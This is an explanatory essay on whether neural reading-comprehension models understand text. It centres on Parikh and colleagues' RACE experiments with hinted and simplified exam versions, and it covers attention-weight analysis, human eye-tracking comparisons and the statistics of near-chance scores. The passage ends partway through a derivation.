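# Do Neural Reading-Comprehension Models Understand Language or Only Learn Patterns in Their Training Data?

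## The reading exam, the models that took it and the claim about them

Reading-comprehension models are computer programs that answer questions about a passage of text, and people disagree about how far a good score shows that a model understands the passage. In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) trained five models on school exams whose passages contained the answer. The models scored 95 to 99% on further exams with the same hints, but 27 to 29% on the original exam, where guessing gives 25%. They concluded that such models are "only capable of learning patterns in the training data" and show no understanding of language.

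In the altered exam, called the *hinted exam* here, each passage opens with a notice that the answer is at the end and closes by stating it. The *hinted-training experiment* consists of training on the hinted exam and testing on the original. The five models are *neural readers*, a family of networks from 2016 to 2018 that learned the task almost entirely from a single collection of questions. This limited training matters a good deal for the conclusion, and so does the exam, which was hard for these models even before it was altered.

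### How the task works and how researchers score it

In machine reading comprehension, a model answers questions about a given passage, and its answers are scored against known ones. Researchers divide a collection of such questions into a training set, a small development set and a test set. During training, the model gets the questions with their answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its answers closer to the known ones. Researchers use the development set to choose settings such as the size of the network. They then score the model on the test set, which plays no part in training. The training and test questions usually come from the same source, though, so a high score is good evidence that the model can handle more questions of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can handle other kinds.

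A multiple-choice exam measures accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Random guessing among four options gets 25%, the *chance level*.

The other common format has the model mark a stretch of the passage, a span, as its answer. SQuAD, a 2016 collection of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, works this way. Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2016), in *Dynamic Coattention Networks for Question Answering*, describe its two measures. Exact match gives credit only if the marked words are identical to an answer on file. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer, and *R* the share of the right answer's words that the model found, then

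$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the right answer is "Sir Rowland Hill" and the model marks "Rowland Hill", precision (*P*) is 1, recall (*R*) is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, but exact match is zero. On SQuAD's test questions, people reached 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1, while the single model of Xiong and colleagues reached 66.2% and 75.9%. A span marked at random is almost never right, so a score of 44% is further above chance on SQuAD than on a test with four options, where guessing gets about 25%.

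### RACE

The exam in the hinted-training experiment is RACE, which Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) compiled from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. They collected 519,878 questions from three free websites, then removed duplicates, questions that depend on a picture or table, and questions without exactly four options. This left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, which average 322 words each. The training set has 87,866 questions and the test set has 4,934, of which 1,436 come from middle-school exams and 3,498 from high-school exams.

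Teachers wrote the RACE questions to test people, and the answer options need not occur in the passage. This made RACE attractive because, Lai and colleagues argued, a program can solve many questions in SQuAD and similar collections by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. They had crowd workers (people doing small paid tasks online) sort 500 RACE questions by what it takes to answer them. In 15.8% the question matched a stretch of the passage word for word, and in 19.2% it paraphrased one sentence. Another 59.2% required some reasoning, 33.4% within one sentence and 25.8% across several. The remaining 5.8% were ambiguous or unanswerable. By comparison, 20.5% of SQuAD questions required reasoning and 39.8% matched the passage word for word.

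Nearly half the exam's questions are sentences with a blank to fill, according to a count by Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) in *ElimiNet*, a paper about their own model for the exam.

Lai and colleagues published these accuracies along with the exam, in percent:

| | Middle school | High school | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.6 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Sliding-window word matching | 37.3 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
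| Stanford Attentive Reader | 44.2 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 43.7 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Crowd workers | 85.1 | 69.4 | 73.3 |
| Estimated ceiling | 95.4 | 94.2 | 94.5 |

The sliding window is a *baseline*, a simple method to compare models with. It joins the question to each option in turn, slides a window along the passage and counts the words that the window shares with the joined text, giving rare words more weight. It then picks the option with the best match. It uses no neural network and scores seven points above chance.

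The two neural readers add another eleven or twelve points. That is progress, but their scores are still about what a candidate would get by knowing the answers to a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest (43.75%). The hinted-training experiment failed to find understanding, and there was little evidence of it in the ordinary exam either. Oddly, the readers did no better on middle-school questions than on high-school ones, although the crowd workers, and even word matching, did clearly better on the middle-school questions.

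The ceiling of 94.5% is the share of questions that were unambiguous and had a correct answer. Lai and colleagues checked this by hand because they suspected that some crowd workers had been careless with the long passages. No person obtained this score, which is what a hypothetical reader would get by answering every valid question correctly and no others.

The ceiling may well be too high. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, checked the high-school test set and found only 200 of 3,424 questions free of any fault in passage, question or options. Many of the faults are trivial, such as a missing space, and don't prevent a reader from answering. More seriously, they report a 2020 result by Berzak and colleagues, in which human judges agreed unanimously that 18% of RACE questions lack a unique correct answer. If that share holds for the whole test set, the ceiling is nearer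 82%. In the same work, machines answered 47% of the questions correctly without the passage, which is well above the 25% expected from blind guessing and more than the 2017 models managed with the passage.

### One question from the exam

The example used throughout is a sample passage printed by Lai and colleagues about the origin of the postage stamp. In an English village, when the receiver of a letter paid the postage, a girl named Alice Brown hands a letter back to the mailman because she cannot afford it. A gentleman, Sir Rowland Hill, pays for her. She tells him that the letter is empty and that her fiancé Tom has put signs on the envelope, a cross to show that he is well and a circle to show that he has found work. Hill decides that postage should cost much less, perhaps a penny, and that the sender should pay it by buying a stamp. The government accepts his plan, and the first stamp,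 the Penny Black, appears in 1840.

One question is a sentence with a blank: "The idea of using stamps was thought of by _." The options are the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown, and Tom, and the correct answer is Sir Rowland Hill.

A person can answer this without difficulty, but not just by looking something up. All four options appear in the story, but the words "idea" and "thought" do not. The passage says "he said to himself and had a good plan", and the reader has to go back two sentences to learn who "he" is. The government, meanwhile, is mentioned right next to the stamp.

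### How a neural reader arrives at an answer

The Stanford Attentive Reader is the simplest of the five. Chen, Bolton and Manning built it to fill blanks in summaries of news stories (*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, 2016), and Lai and colleagues adapted it to choose among four options. It processes the stamp question in the following steps.

The network replaces each word with a vector, which is a list of 100 numbers. The starting values come from GloVe, a published table computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors, so "stamp" should be closer to "postage" than to "village". This helps with paraphrase, but Lai and colleagues suggest that when a question is about a colour, the options "green", "red", "blue" and "yellow" may be hard for the network to tell apart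 because their vectors are so similar.

**Recurrent encoders.** A word's vector is the same wherever the word stands, so the network needs some way to take in context. It runs through the passage word by word and keeps a running state, another list of numbers, which it updates at each word:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \left(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the state before word $t$, and $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state that the network computes from the old state and the new word. The gate $z_t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state the proposed one replaces, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. Networks with this update are called gated recurrent units. One reads the passage forwards and another reads it backwards, and joining their states at the $i$-th word gives a vector $h^p_i$ for that word. The vector for "he" in "he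 said to himself" may therefore still contain some information about "Sir Rowland Hill" from two sentences before. Other encoders of the same kind turn the question into one vector $h^q$ and each option $k$ into a vector $h^{o_k}$.

**Attention weights.** Next the network has to settle which passage words matter for this question. It gives each word a score by multiplying the word's vector and the question's vector through a matrix $W_1$ whose entries it learned in training (a bilinear score), and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

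$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\left((h^p_i)^{\top} W_1 h^q\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((h^p_j)^{\top} W_1 h^q\right)}$$

The share $\alpha_i$ is the *attention weight* of word $i$. Because of the exponential, a word that scores 3 higher than another gets about twenty times as much weight. If the network gave every word the same score, each word in a passage of average length would get about 0.3% of the weight. On the stamp question, most of the weight would ideally fall on Hill's name and the sentences about his plan.

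**A summary of the passage.** The network adds up the word vectors in proportion to their weights:

$$s^p = \sum_i \alpha_i h^p_i$$

From this point on, the model uses only this vector to represent the passage, so a word with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the answer.

**A score for each option.** A second learned matrix, $W_2$, compares the summary with every option, and softmax turns the four results into probabilities:

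$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left((h^{o_k})^{\top} W_2\, s^p\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{4} \exp\left((h^{o_m})^{\top} W_2\, s^p\right)}$$

The model chooses the option with the highest probability. The formulas include no test of whether an option's words occur in the passage. Adding the sentence "Sir Rowland Hill thought of using stamps" to the passage will help only to the extent that the sentence receives high attention weights and training has adjusted $W_2$ to favour options that resemble the summary.

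Training adjusts the matrices, the encoders and possibly the word vectors to make the right option more probable. The only feedback for each question is which of the four options was correct. This feedback doesn't include which sentence the answer came from, so any weighting of the passage that tends to produce right answers is as good as any other.

### The other four readers

The remaining models differ mostly in how they combine the passage and the question. The model in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reads the passage several times and multiplies each passage word's vector by a question vector made for that word, which strengthens some of its components and weakens others. The Dynamic Coattention Network of Xiong and colleagues computes attention in both directions, with a summary of the passage for every question word and a summary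 of the question for every passage word. BiDAF, the model in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), also works in both directions, but it keeps a separate vector for every passage word and runs further recurrent layers over the whole sequence. *Mnemonic Reader* (Hu, Peng and Qiu, 2017) adds a step that compares the passage with itself, so that the vector for a word near the end can include information from a sentence near the beginning.

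The last three models were built for SQuAD, so their final stage marked the start and end of a span. Parikh and colleagues replaced that stage with the attention-weighted summary and option scores just described, and they left out some of BiDAF's layers to make the experiments easier. These three therefore finish in much the same way as the Stanford reader, whatever their earlier stages do. On the ordinary exam, all five scored between 41.75% and 44.08%. ElimiNet, which imitates a pupil crossing out wrong options, scored 44.5%. When they presented it, Parikh and colleagues described most of the leading models of the time as special cases of one framework. With scores this close, it is hard to argue that any one design was much better at the exam than the rest.

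In their published versions, all five also begin with ready-made word vectors, GloVe in most cases, while the recurrent layers on top start from random numbers. The networks were small; the original BiDAF had about 2.6 million parameters, and Seo and colleagues trained it in roughly 20 hours on one graphics card. The *pretrained models* that soon displaced neural readers first go through long training on large amounts of general text, which shapes the entire network and not only its word vectors, before any training on exam questions. GloVe vectors captured that "plan" and "idea" are related words, but a neural reader had to learn from its training questions, with the correct option as the only guide, that "he" may refer to a gentleman two sentences back or that "not" reverses a statement.

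## Making the exam easier and testing models trained on the ordinary exam

Parikh and colleagues reason that a pupil who gets some share of a hard reading exam right should score well above that on an easier version, such as one with hints that point to the answer. They expect the same of a machine that has learned to read, so if its score stays the same, it has probably learned something else. Other researchers at the time tested neural readers by adding misleading text to make questions harder, and called the results adversarial examples. Parikh and colleagues made questions easier and called the results "non-adversarial examples", which can more plainly be called *easy versions*.

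A higher score on an easier version of the exam wouldn't show understanding, because a program that only counts shared words would also benefit from a passage containing the answer. A score that doesn't rise is more informative, provided a person would find the altered question easier.

### The easy versions

Nine of the edits change the passage. For the postage-stamp question, P1 adds "Sir Rowland Hill" to the end of the story. P2 adds the question followed by the answer. P3 combines the question and answer into a statement, "The idea of using stamps was thought of by Sir Rowland Hill". This is simple when the question has a blank to fill; for other questions, Parikh and colleagues used hand-written grammar rules. P9 is the hinted exam, whose opening notice and closing sentence both repeat the question, so a pupil could answer without reading the story.

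Other edits shorten or simplify the passage. In P4, an automatic text simplifier rewrites it. In P5, annotators who could see the answer kept only the sentences needed to work it out, which cut one restaurant review from 272 words to 56. P6 replaces the passage with the question and answer, P7 replaces it with the merged statement, and P8 replaces it with the answer alone, so a passage about postage stamps becomes "Sir Rowland Hill".

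Two edits change the question. Q1 adds "Answer is Sir Rowland Hill", and Q2 adds "Answer is not the government, Alice Brown, Tom". The other three change the options. O1 turns each option into a full statement, O2 replaces the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, and O3 removes one or two wrong options.

Parikh and colleagues trained the five readers on the ordinary exam and tested them on each easy version. (They also trained readers on the easy versions, which is a separate experiment.) The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

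| Version | What the reader gets | Range of the five readers | Stanford reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | ordinary exam | 41.8–44.1 | 43.3 |
| P1 | answer added to passage | 42.0–44.9 | 44.9 |
| P2 | question and answer added | 42.1–45.3 | 45.3 |
| P3 | statement added | 42.1–44.9 | 44.9 |
| P9 | hints at start and end | 42.0–45.1 | 45.1 |
| P4 | simplified passage | 32.2–43.0 | 43.0 |
| P6 | only question and answer | 46.4–55.7 | 55.7 |
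| P7 | only the statement | 46.1–55.6 | 55.6 |
| P8 | only the answer | 49.5–66.0 | 66.0 |
| Q1 | right option named in question | 40.6–42.6 | 42.5 |
| Q2 | wrong options ruled out in question | 27.8–37.2 | 37.2 |
| O1 | options as statements | 39.0–39.9 | 39.9 |
| O2 | unrelated wrong options | 37.9–43.6 | 43.2 |
| O3 | three options | 50.1–52.0 | 51.6 |
| O3 | two options | 65.0–66.2 | 66.2 |

### Adding the answer and removing the passage

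Writing the answer into the passage made almost no difference. The Stanford reader gained two points at most, and the other four models gained less than one. The form of the answer didn't matter either. A bare name with no context (P1) helped as little as a complete sentence that answers the question (P3) or a sentence that explicitly identifies the answer (P9), though these are very different to a person. Parikh and colleagues include P1 only for completeness, since they see no reason why an answer placed out of context should help anyone.

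Scores rose only when the rest of the passage was removed, and they were highest on P8, which makes the least sense as text. P8 should be trivial because one option is identical to the passage, so a program that counts shared words would score near 100%. But the Stanford reader got a third of these questions wrong, and the other four got about half wrong.

A likely reason is that these readers reduce the passage to a weighted average of its word vectors. If the Stanford reader spread its attention evenly over a 322-word passage with the 12-word statement about Hill added, his name would account for 3 of 334 words, or less than 1% of the summary. In P7 it accounts for a quarter, and in P8 for all of it. The reader's accuracy rose from 45% to 56% to 66%, roughly as one would expect if the answer counted in proportion to its share of the text and the network had no good way of picking it out.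 Even when the name makes up the whole summary, the comparison between summary and options is unreliable, presumably because training never required the reader to recognise an exact copy. This is a guess about the mechanism, but it fits the ordering of the scores better than any explanation based on how easy the text is to read.

P5 is a fairer test of reading, since the shortened passage consists of real sentences from the story and doesn't give the answer away. It is also less precise, because the annotators prepared only 500 questions. That gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points (the typical error from testing these 500 questions and not others). On these questions the readers scored 39.0 to 41.6% with the full passage and 39.7 to 43.1% with the shortened one. The largest gain, for Mnemonic Reader, was 3.9 points, and BiDAF lost 0.3. A gain of a few points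 may not be real. But the readers still failed most of the questions after a person had found the relevant sentences for them, so the length of the passages is unlikely to be their main problem.

P4 provides little evidence either way. Three models lost between 7.5 and 9.7 points on the simplified passages, while the scores of the Stanford reader and BiDAF hardly changed. Automatic simplifiers can drop or distort information, and Parikh and colleagues don't report checking whether people could still answer the questions afterwards.

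### Ruling out the wrong options

Q2 lowered scores the most. A person who is told that the answer is not the government, Alice Brown or Tom can answer without reading the passage. But all five models scored 5 to 14 points lower with this hint than without it, and Mnemonic Reader fell to 27.8%, close to chance.

The obvious explanation is that the network matches keywords, since a reader that understood the sentence would not behave this way. The hint puts the three wrong names into the question, the network favours answers that resemble the question, and the word "not" does too little to reverse this.

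The Q1 results fit this explanation less well, though. Adding "Answer is Sir Rowland Hill" slightly lowered the scores of four of the five readers and raised Mnemonic Reader's by 0.65 points. If the readers simply favoured options named in the question, their scores should have risen a lot. Perhaps any unfamiliar text at the end of a question distorts the question's vector, and a named option also gets a modest boost. The two effects would roughly cancel in Q1 and add up in Q2. Or the distortion alone may explain both results, since Q2 adds three options and Q1 only one. A strong preference for named options would have driven accuracy in Q2 below 25%, and no reader fell that low.

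Parikh and colleagues could have settled this with a control, such as a hint listing three irrelevant phrases of the same length or one listing the wrong options without the "not", but they report neither. Their figures do show that the readers couldn't use the hint in either its positive or its negative form.

### Would people really do better?

Parikh and colleagues expect an average pupil to get almost 100% on these versions, but they tested people only on O2. Evaluators who saw the question and the four options, but not the passage, got 86.4% of 500 questions right. They could usually pick out the one option related to the question. The models, which also had the passage, scored 37.9 to 43.6%.

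This is the best-supported comparison in the set, with a gap of more than 40 points between people and machines, and it has a fairly mundane explanation. In the ordinary exam, the wrong options are normally about the same story as the right one. Checking whether an option was on topic therefore didn't help the network choose during training, so there was little reason for it to develop the sensitivity to topic that people already have.

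The missing human scores hardly matter for P3, P9, Q1 and Q2, since it's hard to imagine a literate person failing them often. They matter more for P4, P5 and O1, where a person would still have to work out the answer. O1 may even make the task harder for a network, because "The idea of using stamps was thought of by Tom" and the same sentence ending in "Alice Brown" share most of their words, so their vectors are probably closer together than those of the names alone. All five readers lost between 2 and 5 points on O1, and Parikh and colleagues don't claim that it makes the task dramatically easier.

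RACE already contains an easier exam, its middle-school questions, on which Lai and colleagues' crowd workers scored almost 16 points higher than on the high-school questions. Parikh and colleagues trained the five readers on high-school questions only. The readers scored 40.2 to 41.6% on the high-school test and 36.6 to 39.9% on the middle-school test. Given the size of the two tests, a difference of about 1.5 points could easily be noise, and only the Gated-Attention Reader's 5-point drop is clearly larger than that. Still, none of the readers did better on the middle-school questions, as people did. The two exams may differ in more than difficulty, which could hide a small benefit from the easier questions.

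### Fewer options

Guessing gets easier with fewer options, so Parikh and colleagues adjust the raw scores by dividing each reader's gain over chance by the chance level. By this measure, the best reader is 76% above chance with four options, 57% with three and 32% with two. They conclude from this that removing possibly confusing options doesn't make the task much easier for the readers.

But the measure has a ceiling that falls as options disappear. A perfect reader is 300% above chance with four options and only 100% above with two. A better adjustment asks how much of the room between chance and a perfect score the reader has covered:

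$$\text{share of room covered} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Parikh and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it needs only their published accuracies.

| Options | Best accuracy | Gain relative to chance | Highest possible gain | Share of room covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.1% | 76% | 300% | 25% |
| 3 | 52.0% | 57% | 200% | 28% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 32% | 100% | 32% |

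The trend reverses on this measure, and the readers benefit somewhat from fewer options. A candidate who knew 25% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 50% with three options and 63% with two. The best readers did a little better than that, which suggests that they often rated the right option above some of the wrong ones even when they didn't rate it highest. This result therefore doesn't support the pessimistic conclusion.

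Parikh and colleagues also had annotators mark the most confusing wrong option in 500 questions. If the same options mislead models and people, removing the marked option should help a model more than removing a wrong option at random. Compared with random removal, four of the five models did slightly worse and BiDAF did 2.2 points better. These differences mean little with so few questions, but they give no sign that the options people found confusing also misled the models.

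### Where the attention went

In the easy versions, the experimenter knows where the answer is, and so can also check the models' attention weights. Parikh and colleagues did this for P2, where the question and answer follow the full passage, and for P6, where they replace the passage.

One test compares the weights with *uniform attention*, in which every word gets the same weight. If the answer makes up 1% of the passage, its words should together get more than 1% of the attention. On P2, the answer got less than its uniform share in 27 to 32% of questions for four of the readers, and in 65% for the Dynamic Coattention Network. Parikh and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign that the attention stage fails. But the same four readers gave the answer more than its uniform share in roughly 70% of questions, which shows some sensitivity to the answer. A share only slightly above uniform,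 however, would have little effect on the summary.

The P6 figures look worse but are less informative. The answer received less than its uniform share of the weight in 43 to 56% of questions. But a P6 passage contains only the question and the answer, and the weights add up to 1, so whenever the answer gets less than its share, the question must get more. The two percentages therefore sum to 100, as they do for the Gated-Attention Reader, where the answer was below its share in 56.08% of questions and the question in the other 43.92%. A figure near 50% shows only that neither part consistently received more than its share. It also isn't obvious that the answer should, since the words of the question are relevant too.

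The other test ranks stretches of text. For a three-word answer, it takes every run of three words in the passage, adds up the weights in each and puts the totals in order. If the answer comes in at rank $r$, it scores $1/r$, and the average over all questions is the *mean reciprocal rank*:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_n}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. A value of 1 means that the answer always came first. On P2 the values were 0.005 for BiDAF, 0.007 for the Stanford reader, 0.009 for the Gated-Attention Reader, 0.012 for Mnemonic Reader and 0.09 for the Dynamic Coattention Network.

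These values are very low. Ranking some 330 stretches at random would give about 0.02, because the answer would occasionally land near the top by luck. Four readers scored even lower, so they almost never singled the answer out, even if they often gave it slightly more than its share. On P6 the values rose to between 0.21 and 0.39, but a text that short has few stretches to rank. For example, the stamp question plus "Sir Rowland Hill", without the blank, has 12 words and so ten three-word stretches, and ranking them at random would score 0.29.

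Four of the readers also have an earlier stage that compares every passage word with every question word. At this stage, the exact copy of the question in P2 scored between 0.024 and 0.08, and in three of the four readers it ranked below the answer, although one would expect an exact copy to stand out.

The part of Mnemonic Reader that compares the passage with itself did much better. In the hinted exam, the passage's opening and closing sentences share most of their words, and this component gave the closing sentence a mean reciprocal rank of 0.496, about what it would get by always ranking second. Although the component found the sentence with the answer, the model's choice of options did not improve. It scored 42.1% on the hinted exam and 42.0% on the ordinary one.

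### Do attention weights explain an answer?

If a model can attend to the right words without answering better, as in that last result, its answers may also depend on words that receive little attention. Researchers have argued about this since 2019.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks on several tasks, including the news questions for which Chen and colleagues built the Stanford reader. They reasoned that if attention shows which words matter, it should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much deleting a word changes the output. On the news questions, the rank correlation between attention and that measure was only 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the network's own but barely changed its prediction, and often found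 them. For one negative film review, most of the weight could move from "waste" to "was" without affecting the prediction.

Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent encoder is responsible. It mixes context into each word's vector, so weight on one word may pass along the content of another. A RACE reader could likewise use Hill's name through the vector for "he" while giving the name itself little weight. Jain and Wallace left out two-way designs such as BiDAF and the Dynamic Coattention Network, so their evidence applies most directly to the Stanford reader.

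Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), removed the largest attention weight and compared the effect with that of removing a random one. They describe the results as tentatively positive for attention, but in many cases neither removal changed the model's decision.

The best-known reply is Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, and that replacing the weights by hand for each example breaks that link. They also argued that the existence of another set of weights doesn't make the original set meaningless. In their view, attention provides "an explanation; not *the* explanation".

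Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments gave some support to this. They fed the weights from a trained recurrent network into a much simpler one that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler network reached an F1 of 0.905, against 0.863 with uniform weights, so the trained weights carried information about which words mattered. They also retrained the recurrent networks with uniform attention, and on several tasks the results were almost the same. They conclude that there's no point in using attention to explain a model that doesn't need it. The same test would have been useful for the RACE readers, but Parikh and colleagues don't report one. If a reader still scored 43% with uniform weights, its attention stage would be contributing nothing, wherever the learned weights fell.

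The dispute continues with newer models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Current language models have many *attention heads*, each with its own set of weights, and results depend heavily on which heads one examines. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that averaging over all heads predicts the effect of deleting text well for some models and badly for others. They then used trial deletions to learn how much each head should count. Attention weighted this way did about as well as methods that make many deletions for every new example.

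Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used a check much like that of Parikh and colleagues, planting a known answer in the text. A passage might state that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage rather than its memory. Attention from a prominent head in the last layer removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. A head chosen from any layer for how strongly it favoured the answer removed about a sixth.

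Two studies lend support to the sceptics. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) concerns instructions not to say a particular word, a problem similar to Q2. Where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model said it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in either case. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. Two models showed no effect, a third showed signs of harm, and in a fourth, gains and losses cancelled out. But Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only over short distances, and their results for longer ones are less certain.

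For the RACE readers, the attention figures are therefore supporting evidence at best. The accuracies are more direct evidence because they come from adding a sentence to the input and checking whether the answer changes, the kind of test these researchers use to check attention. In P3 and P9, the answers mostly stayed as wrong as before.

### How people read the same passages

The attention weights can also be judged against what people look at, as measured by eye tracking. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, used 800 high-school questions from the RACE test set. Chinese university students with good English read a question, then the passage, and then chose among four options. Each question was given to 25 people. Their pay fell the longer they took, which gave them a reason to read selectively. They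 averaged 457 words a minute, almost twice the normal speed for native readers, and got 77.9% right.

Matching the spelling of the options against the passage scored 25.6% on these questions, and matching word meanings scored 27.3%, so the students can't have succeeded by simple matching. The Stanford reader got 47.6%, and three pretrained models averaged 73% after further training on the task.

Zou and colleagues then used each model's attention weights to predict how long people looked at each word. The correlation between predicted and actual reading time was about 0.1 for the Stanford reader and about 0.5 for the pretrained models. Assuming only that people look longer at words similar to those in the question gave about 0.2. The comparison with the Stanford reader favors the pretrained models, because they supply 144 weights per word for the prediction and it supplies one. A plain average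 of the 144, taken after the further training, still gave 0.3. But the same kind of network with random parameters also reached 0.3 when all its weights went into the prediction, so a fair part of the agreement does not come from having learned to read. For instance, people take longer to read long words, and these networks split long words into several pieces, each of which receives attention.

People adapted their reading to the question by spending more time on the line most relevant to it, mainly by going back to reread. When 20 participants in a further experiment read passages before seeing any question, a word's relevance to the later question no longer predicted how long they looked at it. Native English speakers showed a weaker effect than the Chinese students, perhaps because they could take in the important parts without lingering.

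This fits the pupil Parikh and colleagues imagine, who reads differently when she knows what to look for. The Stanford reader's weights bear little resemblance to that behaviour, but Zou and colleagues caution that a model might solve the task by a different method and so distribute its attention differently. Their participants also read ordinary RACE passages, so nobody has yet recorded whether people given the hinted exam skip to the last sentence.

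## Training on exams that contain the answer and testing on the original exam

Models trained on the ordinary exam scored almost no better when the answer was written into the passage. Parikh and colleagues also edited the training questions in the same ways, so that models could learn to use the planted answers, and trained a separate model on each easy version. They tested the models trained on the hinted exam both on new hinted questions and on the original exam. They base their claim that neural models learn only patterns mainly on the results from the original exam.

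### What a hinted training item contains

The hinted version of the stamp passage adds an opening notice and a closing sentence that names Sir Rowland Hill. The story of Alice Brown and the mailman between them is unchanged, as are the question and its four options. The two added sentences total about 35 words, so in a passage of average length, roughly nine words in ten are from the original text.

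The hinted training set therefore contains everything the ordinary one does, so in principle a network could learn as much about reading from it. But training rewards only choosing the right option, and copying from the last sentence always achieves that. The original exam has neither of the extra sentences, so the stamp passage ends with the picture of the Queen on the Penny Black, which doesn't resemble any of the options.

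### Two training sets and two tests

The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| Reader | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on hinted | Trained on hinted, tested on hinted | Trained on hinted, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention Reader | 44.08 | 44.45 | 98.66 | 29.07 |
| Stanford reader | 43.30 | 45.12 | 98.89 | 27.04 |
| Dynamic Coattention Network | 41.75 | 41.97 | 98.01 | 27.64 |
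| BiDAF | 41.75 | 42.56 | 98.46 | 28.25 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 41.97 | 42.14 | 95.07 | 29.45 |

The first column shows that the same networks, trained on the same stories and questions without hints, get 42 to 44% on the original exam, so the exam's difficulty alone can't explain a score of 28%. The second column, familiar from the earlier tests, shows that a network has to learn to use the hints.

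The third column shows that training on hinted questions worked, since the readers got only 1 to 5% of new hinted questions wrong. The Stanford reader, when trained on ordinary questions, had got a third of the questions wrong even when the passage contained only the answer. After hinted training, it found the answer at the end of a long passage and matched it to the right option 99% of the time. Its earlier failures therefore came from training on ordinary exam questions, which had not taught it to pick out a planted answer, rather than from the design of the network.

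In the last column, each reader trained on hints scores 12.5 to 16.3 points lower than the same network trained on the original exam. The readers trained on hints are only 2 to 4.5 points above chance, compared with 17 to 19 points for the ordinary readers.

Parikh and colleagues call this overfitting, which is slightly misleading. An overfitted model usually does well on its training questions but badly on new ones from the same source, whereas these models did extremely well on such new questions. What they learned carries over to any exam with the same hints and to almost nothing else. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as collecting more questions of the same kind, wouldn't have helped.

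### Near chance, but not at chance

Parikh and colleagues describe the scores on the original exam as close to random guessing. Whether they are *at* the chance level depends on the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting with every score. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions. With $p = 0.25$ and 4,934 questions, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points. The Stanford reader's 27.04% is 3.3 standard errors above chance, which a guesser would reach about once in 2,000 tries. Mnemonic Reader's 29.45% is 7.2 standard errors above.

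One complication is that the test questions come in groups, with 4,934 questions on 1,407 passages. If a model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, the test contains less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests. Miller measured this effect on the high-school part of RACE with Anthropic models, and the standard error grew by about 10%. Applying the same correction here puts the five readers 3.0 to 6.6 standard errors above chance. (Pure guesses are independent even when they concern the same passage, so the correction matters more for predicting a reader's score on new passages than for deciding whether it guessed.)

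The readers were therefore not just guessing. They got between 100 and 220 more questions right than a guesser would expect to.

However, doing that doesn't require any reading. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) included a baseline that always chooses the longest option. It scored 29.1% on the middle-school questions and 29.2% on the high-school ones without using the passage or the question. Four of the five models trained on hints did worse, and the fifth, Mnemonic Reader, beat it by about 0.3 points, less than half a standard error.

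Like its length, an option's wording can also hint at whether it is right. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, looked for words that occur in right options more often than they would if wording were unrelated to correctness. In RACE, the words with the strongest link to right options were "and", "above" and "may". "Above" presumably comes from options like "all of the above".

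The hinted exam has the same options, so these clues were available during hinted training too. The Stanford reader scores an option by comparing its vector $h^{o_k}$ with the passage summary $s^p$, which suggests how these clues could affect its answers. Suppose that a reader trained on hints finds nothing it can use in an ordinary passage, so that its summary is about the same vector $c$ every time. Then

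$$(h^{o_k})^{\top} W_2\, s^p \approx (h^{o_k})^{\top} v, \qquad v = W_2\, c$$

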